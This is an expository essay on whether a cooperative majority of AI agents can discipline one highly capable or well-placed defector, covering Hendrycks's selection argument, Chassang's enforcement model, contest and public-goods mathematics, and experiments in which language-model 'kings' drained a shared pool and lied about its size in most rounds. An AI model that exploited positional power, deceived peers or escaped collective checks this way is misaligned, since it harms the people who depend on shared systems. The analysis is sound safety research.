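# Can one highly capable AI defector outweigh a cooperative majority?

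## The majority argument and what it counts

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They write and run code, buy services and increasingly deal with one another. If companies and governments keep handing work to them, a growing share of economic exchanges will involve no people. How people fare will then depend on the dispositions across the population of agents, and on which of those dispositions last.

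The majority argument offers hope that cooperative AI agents could keep defectors in check. Suppose most early agents follow a norm of respecting human interests and refuse to deal with agents that do not. A defector, meaning an agent that pursues its own ends against this norm, then finds few partners. It earns less than the others, so its owners have less reason to run more copies of it, and the norm survives because it was common to begin with. No government has to supervise, since the cooperative majority enforces the norm. The forum essay *Morality as Cooperation Part I* expresses a related hope. It starts from the premise that people may never fully control AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability across the board, and considers whether people and such systems could still share a stable equilibrium. Human society is the precedent, because its members do not all share one another's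 aims either.

The majority argument depends on frequency, meaning the share of agents with a given disposition, with each agent counted once. Frequency is much less obviously the right measure when one agent may control a thousand times the computing power of another, or hold the only key to a system they all use.

### The Darwinian case on the other side

The majority argument belongs to a debate over whether natural selection makes it inevitable that AI will replace people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the best-known statement of the pessimistic side. Hendrycks argued that selection doesn't require biology, only three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argued that AI agents would meet all three because they differ in goals and planning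 ability, developers build new versions from old ones, and users copy what works.

Hendrycks then asked which agents would spread under competition between companies and between militaries. For example, an agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second will tend to do better whenever an undetected violation would help it. He calls behavior "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, so a selfish agent need not be malicious. Good intentions at some laboratories are therefore not enough, because less scrupulous developers will build agents that outcompete the altruistic ones.

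Hendrycks argued that some selection is certain once the conditions hold, but that its strength depends on how fast AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fierce the competition is. He also proposed ways to weaken it. His argument does not prove that the outcome is inevitable, and he did not claim that it did. Even if selection makes a disposition likely to spread, that is no reason to welcome it.

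One of Hendrycks's remedies, which he called an AI Leviathan, is close to the majority argument. A group of cooperating AIs and people would band together against any agent trying to dominate the rest. The model is what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which many weaker individuals jointly restrain the strongest. According to Hendrycks, a Leviathan works only as long as no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and he noted that power and wealth are often concentrated at the very top.

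*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows why any reply to Hendrycks has to identify something that rewards helpful AI systems in particular. Suppose a family of AI systems uses resources to help people, and people become richer as a result. Every AI system that depends on people then gains, including those that contributed nothing, but only the helpful family gives up resources. These shared benefits therefore cannot make helpfulness spread. In Lo and Zhao's model, people reward helpful systems by giving them priority when restoring AI after a shared failure. The reward disappears if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from the rest, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. In the majority argument, the other agents provide the reward by choosing whom to deal with.

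### Why a common norm can hold

Selection is frequency-dependent when the success of a disposition depends on how common it is. A small game shows how this could protect a norm. Agents meet in random pairs, and each earns a payoff that depends on its own disposition and its partner's:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 3 | 0 |
| Defector earns | 2 | 1 |

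Let q be the frequency of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3q on average, and a defector earns 2q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q. These payoffs are equal at q = 1/2. Cooperators do better and spread when q is above 1/2, and they dwindle when it is below. At 99% cooperators, a defector earns 1.99 and a cooperator earns 2.97.

The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a forecast. A disposition's frequency grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

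dq/dt = q (f_C − f̄)

Here f_C is the cooperators' payoff and f̄ is the average payoff over everyone. For the game above, this becomes dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The population therefore moves toward all cooperators or all defectors, depending on where it starts.

Evolutionary stability is the property of a disposition that, once common, it cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave it an exact form. Write E(A, B) for what A earns on meeting B. A resident strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, against every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

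- E(I, I) > E(J, I): residents do better against residents than the newcomer does.
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J): the two do equally well against residents, but residents do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

Cooperation meets the first condition because 3 exceeds 2, and defection meets it because 1 exceeds 0. The same arithmetic that protects a cooperative population would therefore lock in a selfish one, which is why the majority argument is about early agents.

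The majority argument depends on the 2 in the lower left of the table, which is what a defector earns against a cooperator. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this payoff would be higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation, say 4. A defector's average would then be 1 + 3q, which exceeds a cooperator's 3q at every frequency, so even a 99% majority would erode. Refusal to deal with defectors lowers the 4 to a 2. There is some evidence that rules of this kind can arise without a designer. *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines* (2020) describes a simulation in which agents evolved a "grim" rule under which they almost never returned to cooperation after a single defection. Once this rule had evolved, mutants no longer disturbed the population. The researchers could confirm only a weaker kind of stability, in which selection restores the mix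 of types after a disturbance that is not too large.

### A model of agents that police one another

The economist Sylvain Chassang worked out the most direct formal version of the majority argument in *Interactive Alignment* (2026). The paper models farms run by AI agents. Half grow barley, half grow hops, and a farm can make beer only by trading with a farm of the other kind. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and existing farms gain new ones in proportion to what they invested, so sending beer to people slows an agent's spread. Before trading, an agent can see its partner's constitution, a short list of written principles.

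Refusing to trade with agents that don't share is not enough to keep selfish agents out. If everyone shares with people and trades only with others who share, an agent that drops the trading restriction loses nothing, because there is nobody to refuse. Such agents can accumulate, and once there are enough of them, selfish agents can spread by trading with them. Chassang proved that no finite chain of such rules (share; trade only with sharers; trade only with those who trade only with sharers; and so on) is stable. A recursive rule is stable if it requires each agent to refuse any partner whose rules, including this one, are laxer than its own. Any weakening of the constitution then counts as a violation, and a rare violator can trade only with other violators.

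Even this rule needs more than a bare majority. An enforcer that gives away a share s of its output grows more slowly than a selfish agent with as many trading partners, so enforcers break even only when they make up 1/(2 − s) of the population. If half of output goes to people, that threshold is two thirds. The enforcers' disadvantage becomes severe in a finite population where mutations keep arriving. When mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula for the long-run share of enforcers among N agents is (1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]. With ten agents and s = 1/2, that is about 0.2%. A population of enforcers repels almost every individual invader, but over a long enough time a run of bad luck pushes their share below the threshold, and getting back above it is much harder.

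Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares and excludes only while pragmatic enforcers hold a large enough majority, and otherwise behaves like a selfish agent. With suitable thresholds, a population that can switch between the two types consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. The drawback is that people get nothing from pragmatic enforcers when there are too few of them, which is when people would need them most.

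He also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each starting constitution required agents to return at least half their beer to people, except that the pragmatic one required only 30% when the partner made no such commitment. Over whole runs, people received 14% of the beer from plain altruists, 22% from agents that refused to trade with non-sharers, 27% from recursive enforcers and 33% from pragmatic ones. Refusal clearly helped, but the share declined under every constitution, and under all but the pragmatic one it fell to about 6% in the last twenty rounds. Chassang set high rates of replacement and rewriting to save computing costs, so the speed of the decline doesn't predict how fast it would happen elsewhere. The decline itself has a more general cause, since there are many more ways to water down a principle than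 to restore it.

All of this happens among agents of roughly equal power. Chassang acknowledges that agents can discipline one another only while production stays decentralized, and that enforcement by the population fails once production is heavily concentrated and integrated.

### The premises that make frequency sufficient

In these models, the outcome depends on how common each strategy is because the models assume that agents are interchangeable, that each agent has a negligible effect on the whole, and that strategies with higher payoffs are copied more. Each of these simplifications can make the results misleading.

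Interchangeability means that a defector's payoff depends on how many cooperators there are and not on who the defector is. Without it, exclusion may no longer harm the defector. For example, an agent that grows both hops and barley can ignore a boycott. The premise that each agent has a negligible effect comes from the replicator equation, which describes a population so large that no single member can shift the frequencies. The equation therefore rules out, by assumption, a decisive agent, one whose choice settles the outcome whatever the others do.

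Selection takes time because it works by letting agents with higher payoffs make more copies. If 10,000 agents play the game above, 100 of them defectors, and each generation reproduces in proportion to payoff, the defectors fall to about 67 after one generation and to about 2 after ten. That is fast by biological standards, but it protects people only if no defector does anything irreversible in the meantime. A defector that can do its damage in one act can do it without leaving any descendants.

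It is also uncertain how closely agents built on language models follow the predictions of evolutionary theory. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each against itself, and multiplied all the stakes by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In the replicator equation, this scaling changes only how fast the population evolves. In a finite population whose members imitate the more successful, higher stakes strengthen selection, and unconditional defection nearly takes over. As stakes rose, the language models as a group, by contrast, played less like unconditional defectors. From a factor of 0.25 upward, 26 to 31% of the individual records of play resembled unconditional defection, compared with 45 to 100% in the evolutionary baseline.

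That result gives the majority argument very little support. GPT and Grok drove most of the shift, and the other models followed their own paths. Han and colleagues call the gap descriptive because rules compete for survival in their baseline, while the language models stayed fixed throughout. They also found that in all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. This is even less favorable to the majority argument, since agents have to react to what their partners do if they are to starve out defectors.

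### When strength differs

Economists have a standard tool for rivals of unequal strength. A contest success function converts the efforts of the contestants into their chances of winning, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list tournaments, lobbying for privileges, armed conflict and sports among its uses. In the most common version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, agent i wins with probability

p_i = x_i^m / Σ_j x_j^m

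where x_i is the agent's strength and the sum runs over all contestants. For AI agents, strength can stand for resources multiplied by capability, that is, by how much the agent achieves with a given amount of resources. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest: how strongly a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. As Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out, one can also read p_i as the share of the prize that each side takes.

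This formula requires few assumptions, which is a better reason to rely on it than its popularity, although *Success functions in large contests* (2024) confirms that Tullock's form and its relatives dominate the work on finite contests. Following earlier work by Stergios Skaperdas, *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) starts from two axioms. The first is that more effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning until that chance reaches certainty. The second is that a contestant's chance equals the chance that someone in its group wins, multiplied by its chance in a contest within that group alone. These axioms imply that each contestant's chance is its score divided by the sum of all scores. If, in addition, everyone's score follows the same rule and only ratios of strength matter, the score must be strength raised to a fixed power.

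Now put one defector of strength 2 against 99 cooperators of strength 1. The defector's chance of winning depends on m, and on whether the 99 fight as separate contestants or pool their strength and fight as one:

| Decisiveness m | Against 99 separate agents | Against the 99 acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 24% | about 1 in 300 million |
| 10 | 91% | practically zero |

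In the middle column, cooperators make up 99% of the population and hold about 99% of the total strength in every row. Only the decisiveness changes, and as it rises, the defector goes from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory. The odds are even at m ≈ 6.6, where 2^m reaches 99.

The exponent m determines what to count. At m = 0, strength is irrelevant and each of the 100 agents wins 1% of the time, so counting heads is enough. At m = 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. As m grows, the outcome depends increasingly on which agent is strongest, and when m is very large, a cooperative majority is safe only if it includes that agent. No single value of m will fit AI agents in general, because a contest for customers and a contest for control of a computer network may not be equally decisive.

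In the right-hand column, the majority regains the advantage if it can act together. Partial unity is enough here. If the 99 form 33 teams of three, each team has strength 3, and at m = 10 the chance of winning for a defector twice as strong as each of the others falls from 91% to 0.05%. But even full coordination does not protect the majority from a strong enough defector. To have even odds against all 99 at once, the defector needs a strength of 99, whatever the value of m. This is the limit set by Hendrycks's condition that no agent be stronger than the rest combined. A defector of strength 1,000 beats the united 99 about 91% of the time even at m = 1.

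The formula holds strengths fixed, so it leaves out winner-take-all dynamics, in which a small lead grows until the leader holds nearly everything. Another limit is that it depends on the ratio between the two sides' commitments. Hirshleifer also considered a version that depends on the difference, so that a side with 101 units against 100 has the same edge as one with 2 against 1. Under that version, a modest proportional lead of one very large power over another could be overwhelming.

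### Sum, best shot and weakest link

Many of the things a cooperative majority is supposed to secure are conditions everyone shares, such as a working financial system or the absence of an engineered pandemic. Many agents jointly produce or destroy these conditions. Economists long assumed that the amount of such a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules for combining contributions matter in practice.

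If 99 agents each contribute 1 and a defector contributes 0, the community gets 99 under the sum rule, and the missing contribution makes little difference. Money for a common fund adds up this way, as does any harm that grows with the number of offenders. In these cases, the frequency of defection is a fair guide to its effect, as long as contributions are of similar size.

Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest single contribution, which is 1. The search for a cure follows this rule because one success is enough and near misses add nothing. The rule favors the majority if the most capable agent cooperates. It works against the majority when the "contribution" is an attack, because one attacker with enough capability can succeed where every weaker one has failed.

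Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, which is 0. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. Hirshleifer associated the rule with situations in which each individual has a veto over the total, and a veto requires no particular strength. A defector of strength 2 therefore has no advantage over one of strength 0.1, provided each is responsible for a section of the wall.

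Under this rule, a larger cooperative population can be less safe. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of keeping the norm, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37% for 100 agents and 0.004% for 1,000. The expected share of cooperators is 99% in both cases.

The two sides of the same event can also follow different rules. An intruder needs only one way into a system, so it follows the best-shot rule, while the defenders must secure every entrance, so they follow the weakest-link rule. How badly this hurts the defenders depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount.

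The weakest-link rule does, however, give willing members more incentive to contribute. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments supported this. The likely reason is that nobody can make up for a missing section of the wall, so each person can see that their effort matters. This should help a cooperative majority whose members are merely lazy, but it gives a defector that gains from the breach no reason to hold its section.

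## Shared-resource games with one powerful player

Agents that share a resource usually deal with one another more than once, so the boycott described in the majority argument can also protect a common fund. If one agent stops contributing, the others can stop too. Game theory shows exactly how well this boycott works against one player who is much richer than the rest.

### How rich a player can be before a boycott fails

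In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) analyzed a repeated public goods game whose players may differ in wealth and skill. In every round, each player receives an endowment, like a regular income, and decides how much of it to contribute to a common project. In the simplest version, every unit contributed returns b units to each player, including the contributor. Since b is below 1, a player always gets back less from its own contribution than it put in. But b times the number of players is above 1, so the group gains. After each round, another follows with probability d, so future rounds matter more when d is higher.

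Let all the endowments add up to 1, and let one rich player receive a share w of them. Suppose everyone has been contributing everything, and the rich player considers keeping its endowment from now on. It saves w per round but gives up the bw that its own contribution would have returned, so it gains (1 − b)w. The others respond by contributing nothing. Their contributions came to 1 − w in total, so the rich player loses b(1 − w) per round. The gain starts now and the loss starts one round later, which is why the loss carries the factor d. Contributing is the better choice if

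d · b(1 − w) ≥ (1 − b)w

Solving for w gives the largest share of the endowments that a boycott can keep in line:

w ≤ db / (1 − b + db)

With b = 0.4 and d = 0.9, the limit is 37.5%. Here is what a rich player earns at three levels of wealth if the group's total income is 100:

| Rich player's income | Per round if all contribute | In the round it defects | Per round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
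| 30 | 40 | 58 | 30 |
| 39 | 40 | 63.4 | 39 |
| 60 | 40 | 76 | 60 |

At an income of 30, the rich player loses more from the boycott than it gains in the first round. At 39, it still loses from the boycott, but less than it gains in the first round. At 60, it is better off when nobody contributes than when everybody does, so the threat of a boycott can't deter it. More patience doesn't change this, because as d approaches 1, the limit rises only to b, which is 40% here.

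The number of other players does not appear in the formula. Three players who together hold 40% of the endowments have as much leverage over the rich player as 3,000 players who hold the same 40%, because leverage depends only on the total they can withhold. So even when the majority can only refuse to contribute, the outcome depends on how resources are divided, not on how many players are on each side.

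This holds as long as b stays fixed, as it would for a project that gives each player the same benefit however many players there are. If the players instead divide a fixed return, a larger group lowers the limit. Suppose every unit contributed becomes two units, which the group splits equally. With five players, b is 0.4 and the limit is 37.5%. With 100 players, b is 0.02 and the limit is 1.8%, so a player with only twice the average income is already too rich for the others to discipline.

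Hauser and colleagues proved that if the grim rule, the permanent boycott used above, cannot sustain full cooperation, no other rule can. They also proved that in every game of this general kind, whatever the exact payoffs, a player whose share exceeds some threshold can no longer be held to full cooperation.

### What raises or lowers the limit

Under the grim rule, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. In Hauser and colleagues' simulations, where players sometimes err, cooperation evolved under a more forgiving rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A player following it contributes everything if all players gave the same fraction of their endowments in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. After a lapse, everyone contributes nothing for one round and then resumes contributing. This rule is evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare enough and the players' shares are safely within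 the limit. But a one-round boycott is a weaker threat than a permanent one, so the limit falls to db / (1 − b + d), or 24% in the running example.

Greater capability can raise or lower the limit. If the rich player is especially good at the common project, so that each unit it contributes returns 0.8 to everyone instead of 0.4, it loses little by contributing and the limit rises to 64%. If it is twice as good as the others at using resources for its own ends, it gives up twice as much with each unit it contributes, and the limit falls to about 18%. Both effects would apply to an agent that is highly capable at everything.

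Direct sanctions help because they let the others do more than withhold their own contributions. If they can fine a defector 10% of the group's total income in every later round, the limit rises from 37.5% to about 47%. This assumes that they can collect the fine, which against a powerful agent depends on who is stronger. Hauser and colleagues add that unequal groups may disagree about which norm to enforce, and that richer members may be able to corrupt the enforcers.

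The others can also ask for smaller contributions. Halving only the rich player's contribution raises the limit to about 55%, but halving everyone's has no effect because the rich player's savings and losses shrink together. With these numbers, the others can get at most 60 units from the rich player for every 100 they contribute. A player with 90% of all income would therefore contribute at most about 7% of it, while everyone else contributes all of theirs.

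| Change to the running example | Largest share the others can discipline |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| One-round boycott instead of a permanent one | 24% |
| Rich player twice as good at private use | 18% |
| Rich player's contributions worth twice as much to everyone | 64% |
| Fine of 10% of total income in each later round | 47% |
| Rich player owes only half its income | 55% |

Cooperation with a very rich player is therefore possible above the limit, but the terms become increasingly lopsided. For people who hope a cooperative majority will protect them, those terms matter as much as whether any cooperation survives.

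In this theory, inequality can sometimes help cooperation. In one of Hauser and colleagues' three-player examples, the future carries little weight (d = 0.3), and the most productive player gets back about 97% of what it contributes. Full cooperation fails if the three have equal endowments, but it works if the most productive player has 80% of the total endowment, the next has 20% and the last has nothing. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024) found that more productive players should have larger endowments whether the goal is to maximize the group's welfare or to make cooperation resilient, but that resilience calls for less inequality.

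### An experiment with unequal pairs

To see whether people behave this way, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 participants online and paired them up at random. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every further round had a 50% chance of taking place. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity, meaning the factor that multiplied a player's contribution before the two split the result, and they saw each other's contributions after every round. There were five versions of the game, and 203 of the 218 pairs finished:

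| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Share of endowments contributed | Gain over endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72% | 43% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49% | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73% | 44% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 74% | 55% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 46% | 23% |

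The second row is a good test of the theory because the rich player's 75% share lies between the two limits. With b = 0.8 and players who value future rounds almost as much as the current one, a permanent boycott can deter defection by a player with a share of up to 80%, but a one-round boycott can do so only up to 67%. Contributions were about a third lower than under full equality. This suggests the stricter limit is the better guide to what people do, although one experiment with one level of inequality can't settle it.

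In the last row, the rich player has no selfish reason to want full cooperation, because each player gets 72.5 tokens if both contribute everything, and the rich player starts with 75. Rich players in this version contributed 40% of their endowments, and their poorer partners contributed 63%. The rich players matched or exceeded their partner's previous contribution, as a fraction of endowment, in only 45% of rounds, compared with 70 to 90% for most players elsewhere in the experiment. They earned 79.5 tokens per round, and their partners earned 43.5.

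Even so, the rich players did not stop contributing. In 12% of rounds, both players gave exactly 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's tokens and a third of the richer player's. They had apparently settled on giving equal amounts rather than equal shares of their tokens. Some people will keep contributing when a purely selfish player would stop, but this result is no reason to expect the same of an AI agent with different aims.

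### Taking from a common pool

In all of these games, a rich player can do no worse than keep what it already owns. In a fishery or a shared computing cluster, a player can also take what the others have left, so an agent's position may matter more than its wealth.

James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker studied how people share a resource when one player has more power in a 2011 laboratory experiment known as "Bosses and Kings". The experiment put 280 people into groups of four, and each group played once. In one version, all four decided at the same time how much to take from a common pool of $120, up to $30 each. In another, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" saw their choices before taking up to $30. In the third, the player who chose last was a "king" who could take everything that was left.

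Kings took $18.16 on average when the money started in a common pool. They took only $0.63 in a variant where the money started out as each player's own and the peasants (the three who moved first) chose how much to put into the pool. The payoffs were the same in both games, so they alone cannot explain the difference. People seem to have been much more reluctant to take what others had visibly given than to take from a pool that belonged to everyone.

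Researchers had already had language models manage shared resources, but only as equals. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents built on language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. All but a small fraction of the models failed to sustain the resource, mostly because they did not work out the long-term consequences of their actions.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) combines the two lines of work in a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each round, they take money in multiples of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone. A full pool therefore recovers completely if the four take no more than $60 in total, or $15 each. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone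 left behind.

There are four conditions. In the first, all four agents are equal and each can take up to $30. In the second, a boss moves last with the same cap. In the third, a king moves last with no cap. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and it can lie. Borah ran each condition five times per model. For six of the eleven models, the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was:

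| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the average survival rate was 35% lower under a boss than among equals, 73% lower under a king and 87% lower under a king who could lie. GPT-4o was the clearest exception. It and Gemini-3.1-Flash were the only models whose pool survived every run under an honest king, but GPT-4o still lost the pool in two of five runs when the king could lie.

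GPT-5's results are the most difficult for the majority argument. All four agents are the same model, so any count of dispositions would treat them as identical. They preserved the pool in every run among equals but never under a king. Someone who had tested GPT-5 only among equals would have counted four reliable cooperators. A disposition observed among agents of equal power may therefore not carry over to an agent that later gains power, and the frequency of defectors is hard to measure if the same agent cooperates in one position and defects in another.

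When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the results barely changed. The change tested whether the word "king" was itself responsible, since language models are trained on many stories about greedy kings. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still lost it in all five, after about one round.

### What three subordinates can do

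The cap greatly affects how much the three workers can achieve. If the boss takes its maximum of $30 and each worker takes $9, the total is $57, the remaining $63 doubles, and the pool is full again. The workers can repeat this every round, even if the boss always takes its maximum.

They cannot do so while taking what would normally be their fair share, an eighth of the pool each. In the first round, they would take $15 each and the boss $30, leaving $45, which doubles to $90. Rounding their share down to the nearest $3, they would take $9 each from the $90 in round two, $6 each from $66 in round three, and $3 each from $36 in round four. The boss would then take the last $27, and the pool would collapse. Each worker would earn $35 in total, compared with $225 from taking $9 in all twelve rounds.

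GPT-5's workers seem to have yielded in this way. If each worker takes $9 and the boss $30 for eleven rounds, and everyone takes as much as possible in the last, the four together earn $942, which is the average Borah reports for GPT-5 under a boss. The boss would end up with about $293 and each worker with $216. The survival rate counts these runs as complete successes, although they succeeded because three agents made up for the fourth taking too much.

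Peasants can't protect the pool from a king by taking less. If they take nothing, they leave the king $120 instead of $75. They also can't threaten to retaliate later, because once a king has emptied the pool, they have nothing left to withhold. GPT-4o-mini's peasants never took more than their fair share, and its king took an average of $72.60 in the first round, about 96% of what was there.

Emptying the pool was also bad for the king. After three peasants have taken $15 each, a king that seizes the remaining $75 earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns $20 and the pool refills, which comes to $240 over twelve rounds. Seizing everything earns the king more only in the last round. Of the six models in the table, GPT-4o and o3 had the best records under a king, and in their successful runs the king roughly followed this strategy, taking little at first and a large share at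 the end. When Borah asked the six models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that paid more overall, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time.

SovSim therefore shows that one agent in the right position can ruin a shared resource, but it doesn't show that a highly capable defector would choose to. A shrewder selfish king would preserve the pool and take more than its share each round, and lying would help. If it announced a pool of $72 when the pool held $120, peasants taking their fair share would take $9 each. The king could then take $33 in every round without shrinking the pool, and earn $26 instead of $20. A simulation that measures only survival would score this king as a cooperator. Kings that could lie did so in 94% of rounds, and in five of the six models tested they understated the pool. Most of them then took too much anyway.

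### How much weight SovSim can bear

Borah's main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.86, across the eleven models, between the leader's extraction rate and the number of rounds the pool lasted. The extraction rate is the average fraction that the boss or king took of what the others left. Borah takes this correlation as evidence that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool.

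Part of this correlation is built into the rules. A king that takes everything in the first round has an extraction rate of 100% and ends the game immediately. A king that does the same in round twelve, after eleven rounds of restraint, has a low average rate and a pool that survived. The correlation is still informative, since the pool could have collapsed mainly because of the other three agents, but it is weaker evidence of causation than one might assume from its size.

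In some models, the other three players did contribute to the collapse. o4-mini's peasants took more than their fair share in every round under a king, though even among equals, o4-mini lost the pool in three of five runs. o3's peasants exceeded their fair share 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the king. GPT-5's peasants exceeded theirs 64% of the time, starting on average before the end of the second round. In their written reasoning, they often treated restraint as futile under a king with no limits. A powerful agent can apparently undermine cooperation before it has done anything wrong, because the others expect it to take too much. The difference between runs with and without a king includes both this effect and the king's own greed, and Borah's design does not separate the two.

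The experiment is also small. Five runs per condition can distinguish 5 out of 5 from 0 out of 5, but not 2 from 3. Nine of the eleven models date from 2025 or earlier. Every group consisted of four copies of one model, so no run pitted a selfish model against three cooperative ones. The agents could not talk, punish or form coalitions, all of which real communities tend to rely on. With these tools, three peasants might have agreed on terms with the king or removed it.

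All four agents in SovSim had the same abilities, and the king owned no more than the peasants did. Its power came from its position, because the rules gave it the last move and the right to take everything. Adding more peasants would not have changed that right, whereas a boss's $30 cap would matter less as the group and its pool grew. For AI agents, comparable power would depend on who holds the administrator's password to a shared system and whether the system limits what that password can do.

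### When stealing weakens the thief

A study of much simpler agents points the other way. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 16,384 computer programs, each made of 32 random bytes, and let them evolve. In every round, a program was joined to a partner in a shared stretch of memory, and it could reproduce only by evolving code that copied itself over the partner.

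Every program received 24 units of energy per round, used one unit for each instruction it executed, and could store at most 255. Programs with more energy also ran faster, because the chance that a program, and not its partner, executed the next instruction was its share of their combined energy. This is the contest formula from the previous section with a decisiveness of 1. A program with 150 units facing one with 50 would execute three of every four instructions.

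One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Suppose a program uses 11 units to copy itself and a thief takes 16. Two honest programs then gain 13 units each. A thief gains 25.8 from an honest partner, who loses 3, and two thieves gain 9.8 each. A program gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The programs couldn't remember past encounters, and in the basic version they met at random. Under the replicator equation, thieves would take over from any starting point.

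In the simulation, programs that stole remained a minority, and the amount stolen settled at a low level even when programs could evolve how much to take. Jha and colleagues trace this to the link between energy and reproduction. Thieves that meet each other use up energy, which slows them down and leaves them more exposed to mutations that break their code before they have finished copying it. Honest programs build up reserves and are faster in later encounters. In one case that the researchers followed step by step, an honest program used its speed to stop a thief partway through its code and overwrite it. Thieves were still a minority in a test without mutation, so mutation alone did not explain the result. In that test, thieves that stole 32 units at a time did significantly worse than those that stole 16.

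The thieves' energy payoff was thus a poor guide to how well they spread, because they also needed time to turn energy into copies of themselves. This is encouraging for the majority argument, because it means cooperators can become the stronger side without coordinating, and without remembering or even recognizing defectors, if defection reduces the defector's own capacity to act.

That condition may not hold for more sophisticated agents. Stolen money or computing time is often worth about as much to the thief as to the owner, and the study left out theft without losses. "Cooperative" also has a narrow meaning here, since the honest programs didn't steal energy but still reproduced by erasing their partners. No program could gain power over many others, because each met one partner per round and could overwrite only that one. Even the strongest program therefore had a negligible effect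 on a population of 16,384.

The results were less favorable when some programs received more energy than others. Populations that mixed at random collapsed into simpler programs with little energy, but populations on a grid, where each program interacted only with its four immediate neighbors, kept their energy and complexity. Efficient replicators appeared first in the energy-rich areas and later spread to the poorer ones.

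## How blockchains count participants who can copy themselves

The owner of a program can run as many copies of it as they can pay for, so a majority of software agents is easy to fake. Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to get computers owned by strangers to agree on a shared record. Their early solutions counted machines, which fails once one participant can appear as many, so Bitcoin and the currencies that followed it count computing power or money instead.

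### Agreement when some machines lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied how computers can agree on a value when some of them are faulty and may send conflicting messages to the others. They described the computers as generals who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

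Three generals can't solve this if one of them is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 might receive an order to attack from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may be the traitor and may have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 has to retreat when ordered to, so a traitorous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

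Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has the commander's order and one honest report, which outnumber the lie. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they act alike.

In general, n machines can agree despite f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. A hundred machines can tolerate 33 faulty ones but not 34, so more than two thirds must be honest. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit because a faulty machine can no longer misreport what another machine said, but the machines still have to know which machines are participating.

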